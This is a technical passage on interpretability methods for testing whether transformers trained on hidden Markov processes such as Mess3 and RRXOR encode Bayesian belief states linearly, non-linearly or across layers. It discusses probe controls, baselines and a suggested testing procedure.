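Kernel PCA applies PCA to non-linear functions of the activation. The version that Raval and colleagues use for steering replaces the dot product x·y of two activations with (x·y + γ)^p, where γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. This is equivalent to applying ordinary PCA to weighted products of up to p coordinates. The method assumes that low-degree polynomials can straighten the data. It still ranks components by variance, and it may not recover the underlying parameter. For a full circle, setting p = 2 adds cos 2θ and sin 2θ to the components cos θ and sin θ, but none of the components is the angle θ itself.

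Raval and colleagues tested the method on artificial data from patches of a sphere, and it outperformed straight-line steering when the curvature was high. A sphere is a favourable test because a quadratic equation describes it exactly.

Neighbour-graph methods such as Isomap link each point to its nearest neighbours and measure the distance between two points along the shortest route through the links. They then look for coordinates that preserve these distances. Isomap would straighten the half circle into a line of length π, but a full circle cannot be straightened without a cut. Dyer and Kording point out that Isomap would also reveal that the dinosaur is a single line.

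The main assumption, stated in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry* (2023) for recordings of brain activity, is that the graph approximates the unknown surface, which requires dense data. On the three-turn helix, adjacent turns are a third of a radius apart, but about 6.3 radii apart along the curve. With fewer than about 60 evenly spaced points, a point's nearest neighbour may be on another turn, and a few such false links would make the graph distances badly wrong.

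Raval and colleagues also object that t-SNE and UMAP, two popular methods for plotting such data, provide no function for placing a new activation on the existing map. This rules them out for steering, but it matters less if the aim is only to detect a curve.

Intrinsic-dimension estimates give the number of dimensions without producing a map. One common kind counts how many points lie within a distance r of a given point. Doubling r doubles the count on a smooth curve and quadruples it on a surface, so the growth rate gives the dimension. For the half circle, the estimate is one dimension, while PCA gives two. The estimate assumes that points are spread fairly evenly within the distance r, and that r is smaller than the bends in the curve but larger than the noise.

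In activation space, the last two conditions can conflict. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 activation dimensions. If each dimension had independent noise of one hundredth of the helix's radius, two activations for the same belief would typically be 0.64 radii apart, nearly twice the gap between turns. Averaging many activations per value reduces the noise but requires labels. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged activations and also applied PCA before the non-linear method, keeping 64 components. Applying PCA first brings back the original risk, because PCA may discard a curve with little variance.

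### Fractal sets of beliefs

Splines, neighbour graphs and dimension estimates all assume that the data look like a short piece of line or a small flat patch from close up, but the beliefs of an HMM often don't. Suppose that, in the two-state example, A emits a 1 with probability 0.95 instead of 0.8, and B emits a 0 with probability 0.95. After a long history, the belief in A is between 0.690 and 0.994 if the last token was a 1, and between 0.006 and 0.310 if it was a 0. The upper range also has a gap, from 0.910 to 0.973, which separates histories ending in 0, 1 from those ending in 1, 1. Every remaining piece, however small, has a gap of its own.

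A neighbour graph that links beliefs less than 0.1 apart would divide this set into two groups. A limit of 0.05 would give six, and smaller limits would give more, so no limit is the right one. A dimension estimate would also vary with the distance r, and a spline would pass through gaps where no belief exists. The three smaller triangles of Mess3 overlap, so its gaps are less distinct, but new detail still appears at every scale.

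The fractal detail of the Mess3 beliefs isn't a problem for PCA or linear probes, which assume only that the beliefs lie in a flat space. The Mess3 fractal lies in a flat triangle, and a linear encoding keeps it flat. The methods have difficulty when the fractal lies on a curved surface, as it would if a network stored the Mess3 belief as log-probabilities.

In that case the set of beliefs is rough, but the map from beliefs to activations is still smooth. For a synthetic process, where the beliefs are known, a researcher can therefore fit the activations as a polynomial function of the belief and test the fit on held-out histories. If adding squares and products of the probabilities reduces the error well below that of the best affine map, the sheet is bent, even if the fractal has many holes.

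## Beliefs spread across layers or only partly computed

Each curved layout discussed so far would sit in a single activation, at one layer and position. But a belief can also be divided among layers. In transformers trained on the random-random-XOR process (RRXOR), Shai and colleagues recovered the belief only by probing all layers at once. A single layer can also hold a partly computed belief, as Piotrowski and colleagues found halfway through a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. In both cases, a linear probe's score can be too low or too high.

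### Thirty-six beliefs, eleven predictions

In RRXOR, every third token is the exclusive-or of the two random bits before it (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). The process has five hidden states: one at the start of each triple, two that record whether the first bit was 0 or 1, and two in which the next token is certain, either 0 or 1.

Nothing in the sequence marks where a triple begins, so an observer has to work out which of three possible alignments is correct. The first one or two tokens give no information about this, because every pair of tokens is equally likely under all three alignments. If the first three tokens are 0, 0, 1, the observer can rule out the alignment in which they form a complete triple, since the third would have had to be 0. If they are 0, 0, 0, that alignment becomes twice as likely as either of the others, because the last 0 was certain under it and had a probability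 of only one half under the others. An alignment's weight therefore doubles each time a complete triple fits it and drops to zero the first time one doesn't.

Following these updates through every possible sequence produces exactly 36 beliefs, whereas Mess3 has infinitely many. The 36 beliefs give only 11 different probabilities for the next token, and ten of the beliefs make both tokens equally likely. Those ten include the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and the belief of an observer who is certain that a new triple is about to begin.

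### The fits to single layers and to the stack

Shai and colleagues used the same architecture for RRXOR as for Mess3. Individual layers, including the last, gave a good linear fit for Mess3, but no single layer did for RRXOR. When they joined the RRXOR activations from all layers into one vector and fitted a single affine map to it, the recovered points clustered around the 36 true beliefs.

For each pair of beliefs, they then compared the distance between them in the map with the distance between the true beliefs, and the two agreed with an R² of 0.95. The map's distances agreed much less well with the differences in next-token probabilities, with an R² of 0.31. For Mess3 both comparisons gave a good match, as expected for a process whose next-token probabilities determine the belief.

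The 0.95 depends on the fit, because the map was chosen to put the points near the true beliefs. If the fit were perfect, the other figure would depend only on the process, not the network. Still, the result shows that the activations contain more than next-token probabilities. Otherwise, the map would have put all ten coin-flip beliefs on the same point.

### What a good fit to the stack proves

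Joining the activations of several layers gives a linear regression more inputs. Least squares can give the extra inputs zero weight, so on the data used for fitting, the joined layers can't do worse than the best single layer. Each layer's activations are also non-linear functions of the previous layer's, so joining them can make a belief look linear even when every layer encodes it non-linearly.

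The exclusive-or of two bits is a simple example of a belief that can be spread across layers. Suppose layer 1 stores the sum of the bits, and layer 2 overwrites it with their product.

| Bits | Layer 1: sum | Layer 2: both are 1 | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe for the exclusive-or has an R² of 0 at layer 1 and 0.33 at layer 2. A probe on both layers together has an R² of 1, because the exclusive-or equals the sum from layer 1 minus twice the number from layer 2. But the probe does this last step of the calculation, not the network. No layer has computed the exclusive-or, and none could use this formula at that position, because each layer reads the residual stream only as the previous layer left it.

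Attention at each layer reads earlier positions at the same depth, so later positions can use several layers of an earlier one. A position's activations across all layers are therefore the natural place to look for a summary of the past, but they may not contain a complete one, because attention can also go back to the original tokens.

Two controls show that the size of the stack doesn't fully explain the fit. The error of the RRXOR fit fell as the network's predictions improved, although the number of activations stayed the same. And when Riechers and colleagues used the stack of all layers as their standard probe for other processes, randomly initialised networks gave poor fits. Those networks also compute many non-linear functions of the tokens, so having many such functions is not generally enough for a good fit. Training could still produce especially useful functions, like the two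 numbers in the table, without the network ever combining them into the belief.

The small number of beliefs also limits what a good fit can show. Suppose every history that leads to the same belief produced the same activation, giving just 36 activation points. If those points spanned 35 dimensions, an affine map could send them to any 36 targets, including the true beliefs in scrambled order. A perfect fit would then show that the network kept the beliefs apart, but not how it arranged them. Even if the points spanned only 20 dimensions, an affine map to random targets would reach an average R² of 20/35, or 0.57.

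The dataset is also smaller and more repetitive than the one for Mess3. RRXOR allows only 1,046 different histories of one to ten tokens, compared with 88,572 for Mess3, and the four layers together have 256 activations for each history. Even if these activations were pure noise, a regression on them would have an R² of about 0.24 on the histories it was fitted to. About three quarters of the 1,046 histories determine the hidden state exactly. These histories lead to only five beliefs, the corners of the simplex, and four dimensions are enough to fit five points exactly. This affects the comparison of distances less, because it covers pairs of beliefs, and 31 of the 36 beliefs are uncertain.

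The shuffling control described for Mess3 would be too easy to pass here, because it would separate histories that share a belief. A harder version would group histories by belief and shuffle the 36 beliefs among the groups. If the stack fitted the shuffled beliefs as well as the true ones, the fit would not be evidence about geometry. It would also be useful to fit the map on 30 of the beliefs and test how well it predicts the other six.

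### What the single-layer failure implies

By the counting argument, the failure of linear probes on single layers is more informative than their success on the stacked layers. A single layer has 64 dimensions, which is also more than 35, so a linear probe would have succeeded on any layer that held one point per belief in general position. No layer, then, contained even this simple lookup table of the beliefs.

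That leaves three possibilities. The layer could have merged some beliefs. It could have kept them all distinct, but in too few dimensions for an affine map to recover them. Or histories with the same belief could have produced widely scattered activations, because the layer also carried information about individual tokens. The layer lacked the information only in the first case, since in the other two the belief could be present but encoded non-linearly.

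In their original announcement of the Mess3 result, Shai and colleagues suggest that we should expect merging at the end of the network. The last layer only has to predict the next token, so it can drop distinctions between beliefs that lead to the same prediction. This is a good explanation for merging in the last layer, but not in earlier ones.

The earlier failures may come from the order of the computation. To determine the alignment, the network has to compare tokens three at a time and combine the results, which probably takes several layers. By then, it may have dropped the first bit of the current triple, because that bit has no effect on the next prediction. In that case, no single layer would hold both the alignment and the first bit. This is speculative, but probing each layer separately for the two could test it.

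A different training objective could rule out missing information as the reason a linear probe fails at the last layer. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer together with a small second network, which predicts the transformer's final activation at the next position from its current final activation and the next token. They prove that if this prediction and the ordinary next-token prediction are both perfect, the final activation determines the probability of every possible future. An RRXOR transformer that met both conditions could not merge the ten coin-flip beliefs in its last layer. It could still encode them non-linearly, because the theorem doesn't restrict the form of the encoding.

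### A transformer built by hand

Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR without representing the belief state linearly. It comes from a June 2024 hackathon submission by Rick Goldstein.

From the second token on, three things determine the belief: the weights of the three alignments, the last token, and the exclusive-or of the last two tokens. The next-token prediction depends only on that exclusive-or and on w, the weight of the alignment in which the next token completes a triple. The probability of a 1 is 0.5 + 0.5w if the last two tokens differ, and 0.5 − 0.5w if they match. A network that computed these quantities would predict perfectly without ever combining them into a belief over the five hidden states.

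A linear probe for the belief would do poorly on that network. For example, the probability that the first bit was a 0 is the weight of one alignment if the last token was a 0, and zero otherwise. An affine map can't compute this product of two stored quantities. Once the alignment is certain, the best linear probe on the three ingredients has an R² of 5/7, or about 0.71, over all five states. Probing several layers together would not help if one layer held the alignment and another held the tokens, because the product would still be missing.

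The hand-built network proves that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it. The good linear fit to the stacked layers of trained networks is some evidence that training usually doesn't. The hand-built network would also be a good test of the probing method. If its stacked layers gave a good linear fit too, a good fit on a trained network would not show that training had produced a linear belief.

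### Partial beliefs after attention

The Bayesian update is sequential, since the belief after ten tokens depends on the belief after nine. Attention processes all positions in parallel, and at each one it computes a weighted sum of vectors from that position and the earlier ones. In the first layer, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so the layer can't use a finished belief from the previous position.

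Piotrowski and colleagues asked what the best available sum would be under this restriction. Let π be the belief before any tokens, and T the sum of the matrices T(x), which moves a belief one step forward without a new observation. Their constrained belief after t tokens is

r = π + Σₙ [ πT(xₜ₋ₙ)Tⁿ / (πT(xₜ₋ₙ)**1**) − π ]

where n runs from 0 for the latest token to t − 1 for the first. The fraction is what an observer would believe now after seeing only the token n steps back. Subtracting π gives the correction due to that token alone, and the formula adds up the corrections as if each token were independent evidence.

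In the original experiment's Mess3 process, each step back in time multiplies the correction by 0.85. The full and constrained beliefs compare as follows.

| Tokens | Full belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) |
| A, A | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) | (1.289, −0.145, −0.145) |
| A, B | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) | (0.514, 0.630, −0.145) |
| A, A, A | (0.988, 0.006, 0.006) | (1.662, −0.331, −0.331) |

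The constrained belief can go below zero or above one, because the sum doesn't make the second A count for less than the first. The constrained beliefs for all sequences also form a fractal when plotted, but its shape differs from that of the true beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 with many combinations of α, the probability that a state emits its own token, and x, the probability of moving to each of the other states. The constrained fractal closely resembled the PCA plot of activations after attention for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the deviations grew gradually outside that range. Simplex (2025) also describes the match as good but not perfect. The original Mess3 process has α = 0.85, which is outside the range where the theory fits best.

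The theory also predicts that the vectors attention adds will point toward the three corners of a triangle, one for each token, and that the attention weights will fall by a factor of 1 − 3x per step back, whatever the tokens are. Both predictions held in the trained networks. The theory also predicts that the first token's vector will be shorter than the rest, because the second position gives it unusually high attention, and it was. The token embeddings lay along the predicted directions, but at the first two positions they had the wrong sign, which the researchers could not explain.

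The theory makes a more striking prediction for processes that change state often, where x is greater than 1/3 and the factor 1 − 3x is negative. At x = 0.5, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in state 1 one step ago is evidence against state 1 now. The corrections should therefore alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head should fail to produce these corrections, but two heads that add opposite vectors should succeed. In the experiments at x = 0.5, one head gave a distorted belief shape and two heads gave a shape close to the true one. This result supports the theory more strongly than PCA plots alone could have.

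The PCA results vary with the parameters. At x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the first two components explained 89% of the variance after attention, which fits a flat triangle well. At the same x but α = 0.2, the first component explained 96% of the variance in the final activations and the second explained 2%. The Mess3 beliefs spread equally in both directions of their triangle, so unless the network stretched that triangle about sevenfold in one direction, most of the variance in those activations came from something other than the belief.

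A linear probe on the activations after attention might not reveal that the feed-forward stage still has to do the non-linear part of the update. For the original Mess3 process, the best affine map from the constrained belief to the true one has an R² of about 0.94 over all three-token histories, weighted by how often they occur. A researcher could easily mistake this for a slightly noisy version of the finished belief. The mean squared error would be about 0.009 per coordinate, more than twenty times the error Shai and colleagues measured at the end of their trained Mess3 network.

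### Why the account fails for RRXOR

The published version of Piotrowski and colleagues' paper extends the analysis to deeper networks, where later layers refine the first layer's partial belief. Later layers can't do this for RRXOR, because the partial belief contains almost nothing to refine.

After a single 0, an observer of RRXOR gives probability 1/3 to the state before a new triple, 1/3 to the state in which the first bit was 0, and 1/6 to each of the two states in which the next token is certain. If the process moves one step and the observer does not see the new token, these probabilities return to their starting values. The same happens after a 1. Every correction in the constrained formula is therefore zero except the one for the latest token, and the formula gives only two beliefs instead of 36. Under both, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a network limited to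 them would never do better than guessing, even though every third token is fully predictable.

Trained networks predict RRXOR better than that, so their attention must be doing something else. In one small four-layer transformer, most heads in the last layer gave less attention to more distant tokens, and the added vectors separated loosely by token. This resembles the Mess3 mechanism, although the constrained formula predicts neither feature for RRXOR. These observations suggest that the formula needs to be generalised, but they don't show how.

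The structure of the process suggests what a parallel solution could look like. The useful evidence comes from checks on three consecutive tokens rather than from single tokens. One layer could gather each token's two predecessors and test whether the third token is the exclusive-or of the first two. A later layer could add up the results at every third position, separately for each alignment. In log-probabilities, each passed check adds log 2 and a failed check subtracts a very large number. A network that worked this way would show attention peaks every three positions. It would also store the alignment as log-probabilities, separately from the recent tokens, so a linear probe on any one layer would miss the belief unless a further step multiplied the two together.

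## Non-linear probes and the controls they need

A non-linear probe could find a belief that a linear probe misses, such as one whose factors a layer stores but never multiplies together. But the probe could also compute the belief from copied tokens, and crediting the network with that belief would be the readout fallacy. Interpreting a good score therefore requires controls, some of which matter for linear probes too.

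### How the probes work

The usual non-linear probe is a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It computes

W₂ g(W₁a + c₁) + c₂

where g is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and both offsets. For Mess3, with 64 activation dimensions and 32 hidden units, that makes 2,179 adjustable numbers, against 195 for the linear probe. A softmax at the end can turn the output into a valid probability distribution.

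A kernel probe stores the activations a₁, a₂, … that it was fitted on and predicts the belief at a new activation a as

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖a − aᵢ‖²)

so the nearest stored activations count most. The constant γ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. Solving a set of linear equations gives the weights αᵢ, so the result doesn't depend on a successful run of gradient descent.

*Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) fits linear, MLP and kernel probes to the same 512-dimensional audio embeddings. It uses the kernel probe as an approximate upper limit, and the gap between the MLP and linear probes to measure how non-linear the encoding is. For the kernel probe, it rescales every activation to length one. Rescaling could be a mistake when probing for beliefs, because a network may use the length, as in the cones that Ray and colleagues found for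 mixtures.

### What a gap between the probes shows

If a network stored only the square of a belief, an MLP would beat a linear probe. But the same gap can appear when the network has done no inference at all. Suppose a network trained on the two-state process merely copied its last three tokens, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. A linear probe for the belief in A would reach an R² of about 0.97. Now pass the output of a linear map, z, through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−z), which is about the mildest non-linear step there is. With

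z = −3.011 + 1.353x₁ + 1.896x₂ + 2.773x₃

the probe gives the exact belief for all eight sequences from an even start. The probe has done the Bayesian updating with four adjustable numbers.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) reports what looks like a real case of non-linear probes calculating a quantity themselves. It probes PatchTST, a forecasting transformer that reads a series in blocks of 16 values, for quantities such as the volatility of a block. MLP probes scored best at the embedding, before any layer had run. The embedding is a linear map that loses no information, so the probes could undo it and calculate the volatility from the raw values. Linear probes improved only after the feed-forward stage.

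The absence of a gap is also weak evidence, because an MLP can fit badly. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), an MLP scored 0.525 at one transformer layer, while a linear probe scored 0.560.

### Random labels and limits on probe size

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing a probe on labels that the model can't have learned. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept its tag wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed on this task only by memorising the tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

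| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 20 points on the random one. A much smaller hidden layer restored most of the lost selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also improved selectivity. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not do so reliably.

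A control with shuffled labels can overturn a probe's apparent success. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fitted MLP probes to six language models to read off the colours of objects. The right answer was among the probes' top ten predictions 82 to 88% of the time, but identical probes reached 88 to 99% on shuffled labels.

One objection is that control accuracy depends partly on the activations, not just on the probe. A random tag is a function of the word, and the activations encode which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives this explanation for a probe that scored 74% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids tuning the probe's size against a control. It measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations,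 and this measure takes the probe's complexity into account.

Researchers who study sequences often shuffle labels in a different way. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) shuffles beliefs among individual training examples, much as Shai and colleagues did, and tests the probe on unshuffled beliefs. *Refit the Probe* swaps whole label sequences between inputs. These are good checks for overfitting. But unlike Hewitt and Liang's tags, the random labels don't carry over from training to testing, so even an extremely powerful probe would score no better than chance.

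A closer equivalent for Mess3 would shuffle the beliefs among the 27 strings of three tokens and use the same shuffled table for training and testing. If the network had only copied its last three tokens, a linear probe would reach an average R² of 6/26, or about 0.23, and a large enough MLP would reach 1.

Even this control can miss a probe that computes the belief itself. The logistic probe above could not fit arbitrary labels on eight sequences, so it would look selective, yet it computed the belief from copied tokens. In a small HMM, the belief is a much simpler function of the tokens than a random table is, so a probe too weak to fit random labels can still be strong enough to compute the belief, and limiting its size doesn't solve this.

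### Token history and untrained networks

A more direct check is to fit the same probe to the raw tokens. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns the comparison into a scale. The floor is the best score available from a limited description of the input, and the ceiling is the best score available from all of it. The probe's share of the distance between them is

(R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

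The highest possible score for predicting a belief is exactly 1, because the tokens determine the belief. On three-token histories of Mess3, the best affine function of the raw tokens already scores about 0.94, so a linear probe that scored 0.97 would close only half of the gap between 0.94 and 1.

For a strong non-linear probe, a floor based on the whole history would also be 1, so the network could not improve on it. The baseline therefore has to omit part of the history, and the process's memory has to extend further back than the baseline does. The process with weak tokens and rare switches, from the discussion of log-probabilities, would work well because its log-odds range from about −6 to 6, and the last four tokens can shift them by at most about 1.6.

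The ceiling matters more when the input only partly reveals the target, as with the hidden state itself. In one of Garg's experiments, small transformers estimated an average effect from noisy studies, and a probe read out the total precision of the evidence. On noisier data, the ceiling on R² fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the probe's share of the available distance rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The drop in R² therefore doesn't by itself show that the representation got worse.

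A second baseline is an untrained copy of the network. Random layers mix the tokens in many non-linear ways, and a probe may assemble the belief from those mixtures. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that even a linear probe can recover any sufficiently smooth quantity from a random network that is wide enough. In the paper's simulation with two hidden coordinates, about 100 random units gave an R² near 1.

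They suggest also fitting the regression backwards, from the known quantity to the activations. With 1,024 units, this reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for a random one. The forward R² was close to 1 for all three. The reverse score can be low even when a network represents the belief, because the network may carry other information or store the belief along a curve. The polynomial fit suggested earlier for curved layouts is a version of this test that allows for the curve.

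### Holding out a region of the simplex

A harder test than a random split is to remove from the training set a whole region of beliefs, along with any histories nearly identical to those in the test set. Suppose a network stores only log-odds, and a researcher fits a linear probe to beliefs spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The probe's R² is 0.998 in that range, but it predicts 1.18 where the true belief is 0.95. If the network stored the belief itself, a linear probe fitted the same way would correctly predict 0.95.

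Failure is harder to interpret when the probe is non-linear. The kernel probe's prediction falls to zero far from its stored activations, and an MLP may extend a curve in the wrong direction, so the probe itself can cause a poor result. Success in a region outside the probe's training data is much stronger evidence than failure there.

### The Markovian Circuit Tracing benchmark

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) applies several of these controls to transformers trained on HMMs with four states and six tokens. The HMMs share a transition matrix but have three noise levels, and the tokens reveal less about the state as the noise increases. The largest emission probability is 0.78 at the easy level, 0.65 at medium and 0.25 at hard.

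X trained five two-layer transformers with 64-dimensional activations at each level, and fitted linear probes with a penalty on large weights. The baselines were an untrained copy and the last four tokens. In the table, the probe error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted beliefs, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of the linear probe, trained network | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
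| Probe error, trained network | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| Probe error, untrained network | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| Probe error, last four tokens | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |

Training gave no reliable advantage, and probes on the four tokens did at least as well as probes on the activations. X concludes that the belief is accessible in these networks but that the probes provide no evidence that the networks learned it. Without these comparisons, an R² of 0.925 would have suggested that they had.

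The experiment's design partly explains this result. The transition matrix alone shrinks an old token's influence by roughly a third at each step, so the last four tokens contain most of the relevant information. The networks also had little training. X stopped each run once its loss was within 0.02 nats per token of exact Bayesian prediction. With 1,200 training sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data, no network received more than about 150 updates, whereas the original Mess3 network received about a million.

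The stopping rule is very easy to meet in the hard version. An observer who knew the hidden state exactly would predict the next token only about 0.019 nats better than one who always gave the tokens' overall frequencies, so a network that ignored its context would have passed. The gap is about 0.36 nats in the medium version and 0.63 in the easy one, which makes it more meaningful that trained networks did no better than untrained ones there. Even so, the benchmark shows that a good linear fit can occur without learning, not that well-trained networks fail to learn beliefs. It also doesn't test for non-linear encoding, because it used no non-linear probes on the beliefs.

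X also looked for discrete states by clustering the activations into four groups, matching the groups to the hidden states, and counting how often one followed another. In the easy version, the resulting transition matrix was fairly close to the true one, with an error of 0.114 nats compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels, but untrained networks did almost as well, at 0.120. Training clearly helped only in the medium version (0.221, compared with 0.271 for untrained networks), and in the hard version the method did no better than chance. Sparse autoencoder features gave no improvement. Results declined with noise in the same way for a second transition matrix.

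Finally, X replaced activations with activations from other sequences. In the easy version, the output changed by 0.236 nats when the replacement came from a different group and by 0.009 nats when it came from the same group, a difference of 0.227. The difference was 0.072 in the medium version and 0.002 in the hard one. In the easy and medium versions, inserting a group's average activation also moved the output toward the matching state's token distribution. In the hard version, the wrong group's average worked almost as well as the right one's.

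These swaps show that the network's predictions differ between the groups. They are weaker evidence that the network computes with four states, because the activations seem to come from the end of the last layer, where replacing an activation amounts to replacing the prediction.

### Mutual information

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It assumes nothing about how the two are related, and it stays the same under any reversible transformation of either one. After two tokens of the running example, the belief can take four values, with an entropy of 1.94 bits. An activation that held the belief, its log-odds or just the two raw tokens would share all 1.94 bits with the belief. Mutual information can therefore show that the information is present, but not what form it takes or whether the network has done any inference.

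Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured it for recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning. They couldn't compute it directly, so they trained another network, F, to distinguish matching pairs of hidden vector and belief from mismatched ones. Its performance gives a lower bound:

information ≥ mean of F over matching pairs − log(mean of e^F over mismatched pairs)

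In one task, an agent sees a clue at the start of a 50-step corridor and has to remember it until a junction. The maximum possible information was 6.67 bits, and the best agents reached about 6.5. Information correlated with reward (0.82), and no agent earned the maximum reward with less than 5 bits. When the researchers added drifting variables that didn't affect the reward, information about them fell during training while information about the relevant variables rose.

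In principle, even a faint trace of every token would give the maximum from the start. The estimate probably rose during training because the belief became easier for F to extract. In practice, the estimate therefore behaves much like a non-linear probe and needs the same baselines.

### Maps in both directions

If a network tracks beliefs, it should also be possible to translate beliefs back into its activations. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both directions on recurrent networks trained on 14 prediction and decision tasks. Each task has a compact optimal state, such as the counts of heads and tails for a coin of unknown bias. They trained one MLP to map the network's states to the optimal states and another to do the reverse. They then ran each system from the translated states and compared its outputs with those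 of the system the states came from.

Translating the network's states into optimal states worked well by both measures. The reverse translation often reproduced the outputs less accurately, which Mikulik and colleagues think happened because the networks kept unnecessary detail. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts, but the network may end in a different state after each sequence. No function of the counts can produce both states.

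Therefore only the reverse map can detect copying, because a network that only stored its tokens would represent histories differently even when they lead to the same belief. This test works best when many histories lead to the same belief, as in coin tosses and random-random-XOR. In Mess3, different histories rarely share a belief exactly, so a flexible enough map could recover the tokens from the belief.

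Untrained networks often matched the optimal states as closely as trained ones did, probably because a random recurrent network gives nearly every history its own state. A close match between states is therefore convincing only if the outputs match too. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) applied the same test to decision-making agents and found that training them to predict their observations brought their internal states closer to the optimal ones.

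The maps can also be too powerful. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm that gives the same outputs, using some reversible non-linear map. Their test swaps part of the mapped state between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised language models passed 100% of the time when the task was to identify a sentence's indirect object. Simpler maps were enough to pass as training went on, so the complexity of the simplest map that passes may be a better measure than the best score.

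### The Othello precedent

A non-linear probe can pass its controls and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the encoding. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello and probed it for the colour of the piece on each square. Linear probes had an error of at least 20%, while an MLP probe's error was as low as 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the transformer, the MLP's error was still about 25%, hardly better than a linear probe's, so the probe wasn't just calculating the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

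In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then probed for a piece's ownership instead of its colour, as described earlier. Their linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, slightly more than the MLP had been for colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes for ownership work even in a one-layer model. The MLP had decoded real information, but the only non-linear step it needed was to combine ownership with whose turn it was.

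The linear colour result would have looked less like a partial success if compared with Garg's floor, the accuracy of a predictor that knows who placed each piece but never flips any. That predictor was right 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the linear colour probe. For ownership, the floor was 81%, and a linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score.

Changing the target won't always help. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, whose representations are clearly non-linear. But according to the paper, there was no known demonstration of a pretrained language model using a variable in non-linear form.

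### A procedure for a known HMM

For a belief b, the obvious alternative targets are log b, log(bE) (needed for a softmax output), and the separate beliefs about any independent parts. The researcher can compute all of them from the known matrices.

1. Fit a linear probe for each target at every layer, using the belief after the latest token.
2. Convert the predictions back to beliefs, with a softmax for log b and by multiplication for separate beliefs, because R² values for different targets aren't comparable. A probe for log(bE) gives next-token probabilities, which determine b only for some processes.
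3. Repeat the fits on an untrained copy and on the last few tokens, and again with one region of the simplex held out.
4. Fit MLPs of increasing size to the belief, with the same baselines and a table of random labels that carries over from training to testing.
5. Plot the errors of the linear probe for b against b itself.

The plot also shows the errors at rare, extreme beliefs. These errors add little to a probability-weighted average, such as the one Emneby and colleagues minimised to fit their Mess3 probes.

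The pattern of a linear probe's errors can identify how a network lays out its beliefs. If the network stores log-odds and the beliefs are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the linear probe for the belief b gives 0.68 when b is 0.7, but 0.96 when b is 0.9. Its estimates are slightly too close to 0.5 for moderate beliefs and too far from 0.5 near the ends of the range, so the errors trace an S when plotted against b. If the network stores two separate beliefs, b₁ and b₂, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best linear probe for their product misses by exactly (b₁ − ½)(b₂ − ½). It gives 0.75 instead of 1 when both beliefs are 1, and 0.25 instead of 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0, so the errors form a saddle.

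| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The linear probe for b is accurate everywhere, including the held-out region, and beats both baselines | The network encodes the belief linearly |
| The probe for log b or log(bE) is accurate and beats both baselines, and the errors for b trace an S | The network uses log-probabilities |
| The probes for separate beliefs are accurate and beat both baselines, and the errors for the joint belief form a saddle | The network tracks the parts separately |
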